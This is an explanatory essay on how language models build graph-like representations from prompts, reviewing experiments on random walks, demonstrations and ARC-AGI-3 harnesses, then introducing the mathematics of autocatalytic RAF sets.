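Park and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by adding up the probabilities it gave to all valid next words. On the line above, if the latest word is "car", the score is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird". In all the models and graphs they tested, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They concluded that the model learns the structure first and can then make valid predictions. The timing would also fit a single process that shows up in the geometry sooner than in the output.

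Accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster past a turning point. Larger graphs needed more context to reach that point, and the amount grew as a power of the graph's size, so each doubling in size multiplied it by the same factor. Park and colleagues liken this to percolation, in which a network becomes largely connected once it has enough links, though they call the analogy loose because their graphs are small.

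A model could also do well by remembering which words it had seen together. To test this, the researchers calculated how an ideal memoriser would perform if it answered perfectly whenever the current word had appeared before. With $n$ words, each equally likely at every step, the probability that a given word has appeared in a context of $l$ words is

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For a ring of 50 words, a memoriser that needs one exposure to a word reaches 64% after 50 words and 87% after 100. One that needs two exposures reaches 26% and 60%. Neither curve matched Llama's slow and fast phases. On hexagonal lattices, Llama generally did worse than both memorisers.

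The baseline rules out less than it seems to, because it assumes perfect recall after one or two sightings, whereas a real copying mechanism might need several and improve gradually. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on grids of nine and sixteen words. It marks when copying a previously seen successor becomes possible, but does not treat that point as a limit on what a model can learn.

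### How sudden is the change?

Park and colleagues describe the pace of the change in conflicting ways. They report a "sudden re-organization" of representations in the abstract, but write in the caption of their main figure that the model develops them "continuously". In appendix captions, they call the change in accuracy "abrupt, discontinuous". In the text, they compare the turning point to a second-order phase transition, in which a quantity stays continuous while its slope changes abruptly.

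The last description fits the data best. The researchers located the turning point by fitting two straight lines to the accuracy curve, a method that would produce a corner for many smooth S-shaped curves. They also plotted context length on a logarithmic scale, where 100 to 1,000 tokens takes up the same distance as 10 to 100, so a climb that looks steep over the longer interval still takes 900 tokens. Kowalyshyn and colleagues call the transition sharp too, but they model it with a smooth curve. The turning point is in accuracy, and the energy has already reached its minimum by then. The geometry appears to form gradually, and predictions then improve much faster than before.

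### Where the grid comes from

Park and colleagues suggest that the model runs something like a search for the arrangement with the lowest energy. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. Some attention heads mainly copy information from the previous token into the current position. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so each "apple" receives some information about "bird" or "house". Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for "apple" is a mix of the word and its neighbours.

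To see whether blending alone is enough, Arditi gave each of the 16 grid words a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Before this step the plot was a shapeless cloud. Afterwards it showed a clear grid. The effect is visible even on the four-word line. Starting from the muddled numbers 0, 3, 1 and 2, one round of blending gives 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 3, and the neighbours' share of the squared differences falls from 70% to 50%. No search took place, and no step in the calculation used the shape of the whole line.

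Experiments on Llama support this. When Arditi switched off the 32 heads that most strongly attend to the previous token, the grid disappeared from the plot. When Arditi instead switched off 32 heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, the grid remained but accuracy fell from about 90% to about 40%, so a visible grid is not enough for good predictions.

One round of blending can't explain why the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear, since the heads that copy the previous token are active from the start. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, prove a fuller account for a simplified transformer. As the context grows, the vectors for different occurrences of a word settle towards a common value $z_x$ within each layer, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square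 root of the position in the text. If attention goes to the word's neighbours, the next layer then replaces this value with their average:

$$z'_x = \frac{\sum_{y \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \pi_y z_y}{\sum_{y \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \pi_y}$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of the time that the walk spends at word $y$. Repeating this over many layers smooths out differences between neighbours and leaves the broad shape of the graph.

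This also explains why, in the original results, the energy falls but never reaches zero, and why the grid in Llama's activations is stretched in the middle and cramped at the edges. Park and colleagues had traced the distortion to the walk, which visits the central words more often. However, the proof takes the pattern of attention as given instead of deriving it from the text. Yang and colleagues report that their assumptions cover more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

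### Moving a word on the map

A map that forms as a by-product may still affect the output. Park and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They took the vector at the last word of a prompt and changed its first two or three principal components to match those of another word, as if moving it to that word's place on the map. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that word. They did this for 1,000 contexts and every possible destination.

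| Change to the last word's vector | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

The map's main directions clearly influence the prediction but do not fully determine it, and Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary. It is also unclear what the edit changed. With only 16 words in the set, a word's coordinates largely identify it, so moving "apple" to the place of "sun" may just make the model treat "apple" as "sun" and retrieve what followed "sun" before.

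Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the map's directions instead of editing them. Accuracy on the grid fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Guessing would score about 19%, so most of the ability survived. Ransome also found that the map has no fixed location inside the model. It appeared in nearly the same directions each time the words kept their places, but the directions barely overlapped when the same words were moved to new places. Each prompt seems to produce its own map in its own format. Lepori and colleagues found that models have difficulty using such maps for other tasks.

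### When the week is out of order

Unlike the words on the grid, such as "apple" and "code", the days of the week have a standard order that could compete with a new arrangement, and language models tend to represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues rearranged the seven days on a new ring so that the usual neighbours were no longer adjacent, then gave the model random pairs of neighbours from that ring.

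The trained order kept the first two principal components. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth, and the energy fell only in those two components as the context grew. The prompt had added a second arrangement without displacing the first. The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first, moved away from it quickly as the evidence mounted, and with enough context followed the new ring, even though the ordinary week was still the most prominent structure in the activations.

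A stated rule can have a stronger effect than a list of examples. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order of the days of the week was a scrambled one. They correlated the distances between the days' representations with the distances implied by the scrambled order and by the usual one. In the largest Gemma model they tested, with 31 billion weights, the correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the usual one. When the text instead arranged the days in a family tree, their representations grouped by depth in the tree, which no reordering of a stored circle could produce.

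The result depended heavily on model size. A Qwen model with nine billion weights kept the usual order, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did not form the new order at all. The place of measurement also mattered. David and Fomin read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. At the day's name itself, even the large Gemma model still had the usual order. Park and colleagues measured at the words, which may explain much of the disagreement. In either case, the weights still encode the usual order of the days.

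### Straighter paths through longer contexts

The averaged vectors show where words lie relative to one another. They do not show how the activations move from one token to the next. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured this in Gemma 2, a model with 27 billion weights. If $v_k$ is the change in the activation vector from one token to the next, the bend in the path is the angle between successive changes:

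$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

An angle of zero means that the path continues in a straight line, which should make the next step easier to predict.

After a long walk on a grid of 36 words, the paths through the model's middle layers were straighter than after a short walk, and the model gave valid neighbours higher scores. Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, straightness and neighbour scores had a correlation of 0.99. However, any two measures that both rise with context will correlate strongly over five points, and the researchers did not intervene on the geometry, so the correlation does not establish that straighter paths improve the scores.

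In their more revealing experiment, each of the hidden grid's 16 places had four related words, such as four animals or four foods, and the program wrote down one of the four at random on each visit. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring places from appearing in succession. After a long context, the model still favoured these unseen pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than pairs it had seen. Recall of word pairs cannot explain this preference. But the words at each place were already similar, so the model may have extended a link it had seen for "dog" to "cat" through similarities stored in its weights, without working out the hidden grid.

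Prompts with worked examples gave different results. When the model learned to match countries with their capitals from eight examples, the path straightened over the fixed formatting between question and answer but not over the answer itself. On riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a collection of mechanisms, and that evidence from one kind of prompt may not apply to another. We can therefore infer little from the orderly map of 16 words in the graph-tracing results about how a model learns a translation task from a few examples.

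### Learning a maze from experience

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) studied a case in which a network needs a map for more than predicting the next word. They trained small three-layer transformers for in-context reinforcement learning. The context is a record of someone exploring an environment, and the network has to choose the best move from a given place. They tested the networks in new environments with unfamiliar observations and a new reward location.

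In a five-by-five grid, the networks often went straight to the reward after a single encounter with it in the record. They took a shortcut absent from the record in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. The representations of the 25 places had no spatial order when there was almost no context, but they formed a grid after 250 steps of exploration. In mazes shaped like branching trees, the representations came to reflect the main forks but not the finer layout.

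As the context grew, the networks also came to represent the same location in different grids similarly, although the observations there were unrelated. This is the opposite of what Ransome found in Llama, probably because of how these networks were trained. Every grid in training had the same layout, so the weights could store that part of the map, and the networks needed the context only to work out which observation belonged where.

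The networks needed little computation to navigate with their maps. In the grid, they seem to work out the direction from the current place to the goal and move that way, without tracing a route step by step. In a tree maze with 127 places, the best move is back towards the root at every place except six on the way to the reward. The networks appear to mark the steps in the record that lie on this path and to turn back everywhere else. They store the marks with the earlier steps, where later computations can read them, so the context holds intermediate results as well as raw experience.

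### What keeps the structure in place

Across these experiments, relations that appear only piecemeal in a prompt shape a whole set of representations at once. "Apple" and "phone" never occur side by side in the walk, yet they end up at opposite corners of the map. This counts as organisation, and no programmer specified the result for that prompt.

Self-maintenance would require the structure to help maintain itself, but here the text and the weights maintain it. The model computes a new vector from the context each time a word occurs, and the map looks stable because the same walk is available for every computation. Researchers calculate the energy from the true graph, which the model is not given, so low energy is not a goal that the model checks its progress against.

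Resistance to errors is the closest thing to repair in this evidence. Yang and colleagues predicted from their theory that a few false steps in a prompt would do little harm, and confirmed it in experiments. A false link between "apple" and "phone" is one observation among hundreds, so averaging dilutes it. This doesn't require any error detection, and if the false link kept recurring, the same averaging would build it into the map.

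## Whether models can use what they build from a prompt

A map built from a random walk is of little value if the model can only use it to continue the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested whether four open models (three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2) could use such maps for anything else. The walks took place on hidden grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models' activations generally came to match these layouts as the walk grew longer, but the match did not always last. On a line of 16 words, OLMo's map formed quickly and then collapsed as the prompt went on.

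### A few tokens later

In the text a chat model reads, special formatting tokens separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Lepori and colleagues used this format to distinguish whether a model has a map from whether it can use it. In one condition, they placed the walk at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to add the next word. In the other, they placed the walk in the user's message and asked for the next word, so several tokens came between the end of the walk and the prediction. Any neighbour of the walk's last word counted as correct.

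Over 1,000 assignments of words to places, the models reliably gave a valid word when they continued the walk directly but struggled to do so after the interruption. Lepori and colleagues found that the maps were about equally good in both conditions, and slightly better after the interruption. They measured this with Dirichlet energy and with the correlation between the words' distances in the activations and their distances on the true map. Extending the walk to 1,500 tokens did not help.

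The order of the layers may be part of the reason. The map is clearest in later layers, and attention in any layer can read only what earlier layers have computed at other positions. A token that comes after the walk can therefore read the finished map only in its own late layers, which leaves few layers for using it. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the map available to earlier layers would help, but they did not test this.

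Arditi's experiments suggest that Llama relies heavily on copying what followed the same word earlier, so good performance on the uninterrupted walk doesn't prove that a model is using its map, either. A better test is a question whose answer isn't stated directly in the walk.

### Two places down

Lepori and colleagues designed such a test and called it adaptive world modelling. The prompt contains a random walk followed by pairs of words that obey an unstated rule. On the 16-word grid from the graph-tracing experiments, the second part might read:

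*apple → box, bird → sand, car → sun, egg → mango, house → rock, milk → math, plane →*

The rule is "two places down", so the answer is "code". "Plane" and "code" are not neighbours, so naming a word that directly followed "plane" in the walk gives the wrong answer. The researchers also used a one-step rule, which would turn "apple" into "house". On the 25-word grid, they added a three-step rule that moved two places down and one across.

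A model can do fairly well on the one-step rule by naming any neighbour. On a line of 16 words, 15 can serve as the question, because the last has nothing after it. The first word has one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so random guessing among neighbours is correct in

$$\frac{1 + 14 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{15} \approx 53.3\%$$

of cases. On the 16-word grid, where most words have three or four neighbours, the figure is 33.3%. The larger line and grid give 52.1% and 31.2%.

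All four models did poorly against these baselines. Their best results came from the 16-word grid, with about 40% on both the one-step and the two-step rule. The two-step result is weaker than it looks, because the six pairs in the example use twelve words and the question uses a thirteenth, which leaves only "code", "opera" and "phone". A model that guesses among the unused words will be right a third of the time. Matsutani and colleagues worked out this shortcut for their own version of the task, and the same calculation applies here.

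To test whether the models had failed to infer the rule from the pairs, Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word in the prompt. Some models then exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid, so they could infer the rule, but they could not reliably apply it to a map they had built themselves.

The activations suggest that the model still had the original map but went wrong because it had not fully carried it over to the words in the example pairs. The same words had higher Dirichlet energy in the pairs than in the walk, meaning that "milk" in "milk → math" held less information about its place on the grid than "milk" in the walk.

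A longer walk did not solve the problem. Accuracy also remained low when the largest Gemma model and others in its family saw three walks over the same grid in one prompt, each followed by three example pairs, with the same words in the same places every time.

### Reasoning models from 2025

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These 2025 models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could compensate for a map that later computations cannot reach. Text a model has written enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. If a model wrote "plane is above sun, and sun is above code", its map would become ordinary input.

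Some of these models did reasonably well on lines, with both the one-step and the two-step rule, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models could apply the rule, since they scored close to 100% when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often answered that it was a grid of the right size, but they did not have to place any of the words on it. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule moved from one place to another, raised accuracy without making it perfect.

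Writing out the reasoning did not consistently help. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when the researchers limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning, but Flash often did better with no reasoning, especially at continuing a walk on a line. Lepori and colleagues tentatively suggest that without written steps Flash had to rely on its internal map, which may have been more accurate than the one it would have written out. A mistake in a written map can cause errors in every later step.

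### Demonstrations from other worlds

In September 2026 Matsutani and colleagues showed that putting solved problems before the question can make a large difference. Each solved problem had its own random walk, example pairs and answer. They all used the same type of map but put different words in different places, so the model could not copy an answer from one to the next. All the words were names of fruit, and the task was to move two places in a fixed direction.

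The researchers asked the same final question after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. They used five layouts: three rectangular grids, a triangular grid and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join). They left out lines because on a line the word two places away is often the word two tokens back. For the same reason, they dropped questions in which the answer appeared two tokens before or after the fruit being asked about.

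Demonstrations improved accuracy in all nine models tested, which were six open models with 3 to 14 billion weights and three closed commercial models. In three sizes of Qwen3, accuracy rose with demonstrations on every layout, then gradually levelled off. It also rose when the demonstrations used layouts other than the one in the question. GPT-6.1-Terra had the strongest reported result, exceeding 80% with 32 demonstrations, even with its reasoning turned off and its reply limited to 16 tokens. Random guessing among 16 words would score about 6%.

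To test how much of this comes from using the map, the researchers shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about which fruits are neighbours. The Qwen3 models scored almost as well as before, so much of what they had learned from the demonstrations was the process of elimination that leaves three candidates. The closed models did clearly worse on shuffled walks, so they were using the order of the words to some extent.

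Another check included only answers that fell among the three remaining candidates. A model that eliminates candidates but has no map would be right a third of the time. With demonstrations, a small Llama model did modestly better than that, and the closed models did much better. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination accounts for a large part of the improvement, but not all.

### The same map in a different place

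Demonstrations did not help the models build a better map. The researchers trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which pairs of fruits were neighbours. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen pair of neighbours above a randomly chosen pair of non-neighbours, so chance is 0.5. In layer 20 of the smallest Qwen3 model, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. Dirichlet energy and the relative distances between the fruits also stayed almost the same.

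What changed was the direction in which the activations encoded the map. For a rectangular grid, the probe finds a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of a space with thousands of dimensions. The overlap between two such subspaces is

$$S = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Pi\,\Pi')}{r}$$

where $\Pi$ and $\Pi'$ are the projections onto the two subspaces and $r$ is their number of dimensions. Identical subspaces give 1, and subspaces at right angles give 0. In the last layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, the subspaces with zero and 16 demonstrations had an overlap of only 0.19. Between 16 and 32 demonstrations the overlap was 0.88, so the map had largely settled into its new position. In layer 4, the overlap between zero and 16 demonstrations was still 0.75, which suggests that most of the move happens later in the forward pass.

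A moved map matters only if the model's predictions depend on it more. To test this, the researchers erased the map from the words of the final walk. For each fruit they took its vector $h$, subtracted the average vector $\bar h$ over all the fruits, and removed whatever part of the difference lay in the map's subspace:

$$h \leftarrow h - \Pi\,(h - \bar h)$$

They did this in every layer, then trained a new probe on what was left and erased again, for 20 rounds. As a control, they removed equally large parts of the vectors in random directions. The table gives the average fall in the log probability of the correct answer on the 16-place rectangular grid. A fall of 0.1 means the probability shrank by about a tenth.

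| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Random, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Random, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Erasing the map did more harm than random damage in one of the 15 combinations of model and layout without demonstrations, and in nine with 16 demonstrations. The effect of erasing the map grew relative to that of random damage in all 15, and the increase was statistically significant in 12 after correction for the number of tests.

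In absolute terms, erasing the map became more harmful in only eight of the 15 combinations, while random damage became less harmful in all 15. In the smallest model, the change comes almost entirely from the random control. Demonstrations appear to have made these models more resistant to damage in general, but not to damage to the map. That is consistent with a growing dependence on the map, but a clear rise in the harm from erasing it would have been stronger evidence. The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe on layer 20 of the smallest model still scored 0.68 with 16 demonstrations, down from 0.76.

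Two further measurements support the idea that the model gains access to its map. As the number of demonstrations grew, the model's representations of the fruits in the example pairs reflected more of the walk's layout, a step that Lepori and colleagues had found to be weak. Attention at the position where the model predicts the answer also shifted from the example pairs towards the walk, mainly in the middle and later layers.

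### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues then tried the same kind of prompt on more varied tasks. In the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. In Mind2Web, it has to choose the next action on a web page, such as clicking a particular button. For Othello, the prompt listed a game's moves without naming Othello, and the model had to supply a legal next move. The demonstrations came from other puzzles, websites or games, and performance improved on all four benchmarks.

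These results are harder to interpret than those on the maps. The models rarely solved an ARC puzzle completely, so the researchers scored the share of correctly coloured cells. Copying the input grid unchanged would score 51.44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 57.24% on ARC-AGI-2. In Othello, a randomly chosen empty square is a legal move 41% of the time. Solved examples also show a model what an acceptable answer looks like, which can raise its scores even if it understands the puzzle or the board no better. The only evidence on these tasks is performance, without the erasure tests used on the maps.

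### Learning a game while playing it

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to what people mean by learning a new world. It consists of two-dimensional, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how the pieces affect one another. Later levels require what the player learned on earlier ones, so a model would get stuck if it understood a rule only in the situation where the rule first appeared. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports that people can solve every game.

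When ARC Prize announced the benchmark on 25 March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. A copy of the launch leaderboard on Elektrine lists GPT-5.4 at 0.3%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also under 1%. The scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, rather than giving the share of games solved, so a model that takes more actions to solve a game scores lower.

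The models of that spring often found a rule and then failed to retain it. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* summarises an analysis by ARC Prize in which Opus 4.7 worked out on the first level of one game that its moves were mirrored. On the second level, it started acting on rules that did not exist, such as "drilling". In another game, it completed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleports the character, and the next level exposed the mistake.

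Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported 1.5%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% on 24 July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. These scores are not exactly comparable with those at launch, because ARC Prize changed its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, explicitly inviting models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost.

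### Two harnesses

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, collects its moves and determines which text carries over from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a company designed for its own model. For Astra, it also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations instead of dropping their oldest parts.

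In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. OpenAI reported that preserving the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the published games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores are comparable because they come from a common set-up. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

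Astra's results vary with the harness far more than with the amount of reasoning OpenAI's settings allow:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW points to the bottom row, where Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness. With effort set to "none", there should be little reasoning to preserve, so the advantage probably comes largely from a fuller record of the game. TNW also warns against a widely shared comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, because the two figures come from different harnesses. Strands Agents, which supplies harnesses, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own. That would be another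 large effect of the harness on an unchanged model, but the result comes from the vendor itself.

The Standard harness carries forward only visible notes, so ARC Prize could see what Astra kept. Astra developed a compact notation for each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player faces. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or a sequence of moves still to make. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote small programs for a maze game with guards and patrols. One program compared its predictions with what then happened on the screen.

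This is a world model in a practical sense, because it represents the state and rules of an unfamiliar game and Astra uses it to plan. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By this measure, the general claim that models cannot use what they learn from a context no longer holds for the best models. But these results measure Astra's play rather than its activations, so they do not show whether its internal maps are more usable than those in Gemma or Qwen. Astra's performance may depend largely on the notes. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that they do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

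### What the structure is bound to

Vieira and Gabora describe the organisation in current AI systems as tied to a task and lost when the context changes. The experiments let us identify more precisely what it is tied to.

The structure a model builds from a prompt is tied, among other things, to its position in the text. In the tests by Lepori and colleagues, the vectors at the walk still held the map after the walk ended and the example pairs began, and the model could still attend to them. But new occurrences of the same words carried only a weakened copy. The location of a piece of knowledge in the text therefore affects how well these models can use it, whereas a person who has learned where the station is knows it just as well in the next sentence.

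The format of the prompt also matters. Adding a few formatting tokens spoiled predictions that the same models made easily without them, and including solved problems about other worlds in the prompt restored some of the lost ability. The weights did not change, so the models must already have been capable of the computation, and the demonstrations made them more likely to carry it out. Failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use a map at all.

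Dependence on the task is harder to rule out. GPT-6.1-Terra could move two places across a map it had just built, but only after up to 32 demonstrations of that move. If the map were integrated, the model could also use it to answer other questions, such as which word is in the corner or how many steps separate "apple" from "code", without such demonstrations. The best existing test of this is asking models to describe the grid, which the Gemini models of 2025 did fairly well under lenient marking.

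Notes in plain text ease all of these restrictions, because any later step can read them from the first layer onwards and use them for any purpose. This is why Astra's shorthand worked across the levels of a game, though only while the harness kept it in the context.

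## Autocatalytic networks: the mathematics of self-sustaining organisation

The maps and notes in these experiments last only while something outside them supplies the text. Vieira and Gabora make a stronger claim about in-context learning, that the representations sustain one another. Their mathematics comes from research on the origin of life, where "self-sustaining" has an exact meaning that a short procedure can test.

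### Kauffman's question

Living cells depend on catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction without getting used up. Most are proteins, and a cell needs other catalysts to build them. It is hard to see how such a system could have started, since every part seems to require the others.

From the 1970s, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asked whether the parts could have appeared together. One molecule might help to form a second, the second a third, and the third the first, so that the group as a whole made all its members from simple ingredients without any molecule having to copy itself. Kauffman called such a group an autocatalytic set, and argued that a varied enough mixture would almost inevitably contain one. If every molecule has the same small probability of catalysing any given reaction, each new kind of molecule makes every reaction more likely to have a catalyst.

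Small autocatalytic sets exist. *Genome Evolution from Random Ligation of RNAs of Autocatalytic Sets* describes a laboratory system of two RNA molecules that catalyse each other's formation, and another with up to 16 RNA molecules. Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues (2020), in *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism*, identified larger autocatalytic sets within the metabolism of microbes that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide.

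### Food, reactions and catalysts

Mike Steel and Wim Hordijk turned Kauffman's idea into a definition that applies to any network. *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) defines a reaction network as a set $X$ of molecule types, a set $R$ of reactions, a list $C$ of which molecules catalyse which reactions, and a food set $F$ of molecules that the environment supplies.

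Choose some of the reactions and call them $R'$. The closure of the food set, $\text{cl}_{R'}(F)$, contains the food and everything that one can make from it by running the reactions in $R'$ repeatedly, with or without catalysts. $R'$ is a RAF set (short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated") if every reaction $r$ in it, with inputs $A$, meets two conditions:

$$A \subseteq \text{cl}_{R'}(F) \quad\text{and}\quad (x,r)\in C \text{ for some } x \in \text{cl}_{R'}(F)$$

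The network must be able to make all the inputs to its reactions from food, and it must contain or make at least one catalyst for each reaction. A chain of reactions that starts from food but has no catalysts therefore fails, as does a ring of molecules that catalyse one another but need an ingredient that is neither food nor made from it.

### Finding the self-sustaining part

Here is a small network, with the catalyst of each reaction in brackets:

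```
food set: a, b

r1:  a + b → c   [d]
r2:  a + c → d   [c]
r3:  c + d → e   [a]
r4:  b + d → f   [g]
```

To find a reaction network's largest RAF set, one starts with all the reactions and computes the closure of the food set. One then deletes every reaction that has an input missing from the closure or no catalyst in it, and repeats both steps with the remaining reactions until no more are deleted.

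In the first round, a and b give c, a and c give d, and from these the network can also make e and f, so the closure is a, b, c, d, e and f. No reaction makes g, the only catalyst for r4, so the algorithm deletes r4. In the second round, the closure is a, b, c, d and e. The three remaining reactions have all their inputs and catalysts, so the algorithm stops.

The resulting set, {r1, r2, r3}, is the maxRAF, the largest RAF set in the network. Combining two RAF sets never removes an input or a catalyst, so the combination is also a RAF set. The maxRAF is therefore the union of all the network's RAF sets, and a network can have only one.

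Within it, r1 and r2 form an irreducible RAF set, one that contains no smaller RAF set. Neither reaction can be removed, because only r1 makes the c that r2 uses and only r2 makes the d that catalyses r1. Reaction r3 is not a RAF set by itself, because the food set doesn't contain c or d, but it becomes part of one when added to r1 and r2. Vieira and Gabora call such an addition a co-RAF and treat it as a way for a network to grow.

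If b disappears from the food set, the closure shrinks to just a. Every reaction then lacks an input, so the algorithm deletes them all. Leftover c would keep r2 and r3 running for a while, but nothing could replace it. In this theory, a network is self-sustaining only relative to a particular food set.

The algorithm is fast even for large networks, because its running time grows at worst as the number of molecule types times the cube of the number of reactions. But if molecules can also block reactions, two RAF sets may each work alone but stop each other when combined, so there may be no single largest RAF set. Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random Biochemical Networks*, proved that deciding whether such a network contains a RAF set is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case is very unlikely to exist.

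### Getting started and recovering from damage

The example has a RAF set but cannot start without help. Reaction r1 needs d as a catalyst, but d comes from r2, which needs c from r1. Reaction r3 has its catalyst from the beginning but lacks both inputs. Nothing happens until some c or d arrives from outside or r1 runs once without a catalyst. Hordijk points out that r1 could run uncatalysed in real chemistry, where a catalyst mostly speeds up reactions that would otherwise happen slowly, so the network may only start after a delay.

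A constructible set, or CAF, is a RAF set that avoids the wait because its reactions can run in an order such that each reaction's inputs and a catalyst for it are already present. The example contains no CAF, but it would if a, rather than d, catalysed r1. The food could then produce c, c could help to produce d, and r3 could follow.

The circularity that delays the network's start also helps it recover from losses. If the running network loses all its d, it still has c, so r2 can make more d. If it loses all its c instead, d can catalyse r1, which makes more c. If it loses both, it faces the same delay as at the start. The set can therefore repair itself to a modest extent, replacing some missing parts without detecting their loss.

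Even this depends on details that the definition leaves out. Reaction r2 uses c both as an ingredient and as a catalyst, so a single remaining molecule of c would not be enough for the reaction to occur. The algorithm considers only which types of molecule are present, not their amounts or the reaction speeds, and it doesn't check whether the network makes its parts faster than they break down. A RAF set is a network that could sustain itself under suitable conditions, and Hordijk explicitly distinguishes its presence in the diagram from its realisation over time.

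### How much catalysis is enough?

Kauffman's critics objected that his argument assumed far too much catalysis. If each molecule has the same fixed chance of catalysing each reaction, the number of reactions it catalyses grows enormously as the network includes longer molecules. Mossel and Steel worked out how much catalysis a self-sustaining network needs.

Their molecules are strings of up to $n$ letters from an alphabet of $\kappa$ letters. Reactions join two strings or split one, and the food set contains every string up to a short length $t$. With two letters and a maximum length of 20, there are about 2.1 million strings and 37.7 million joining reactions, or roughly $n$ reactions per string. If each string catalyses an average of $\lambda n$ joining reactions, chosen at random, each reaction has about $\lambda$ catalysts on average, and the probability that it has none is less than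 $e^{-\lambda}$.

Some reactions will still lack a catalyst, but long strings can form in many ways. A string of ten letters, for instance, can result from nine different joins, and all nine would have to lack a catalyst to put it out of reach. When $\lambda$ is greater than $\ln \kappa$, this gives

$$P(\text{RAF}) \geq 1 - \frac{\kappa(\kappa e^{-\lambda})^{t}}{1-\kappa e^{-\lambda}}$$

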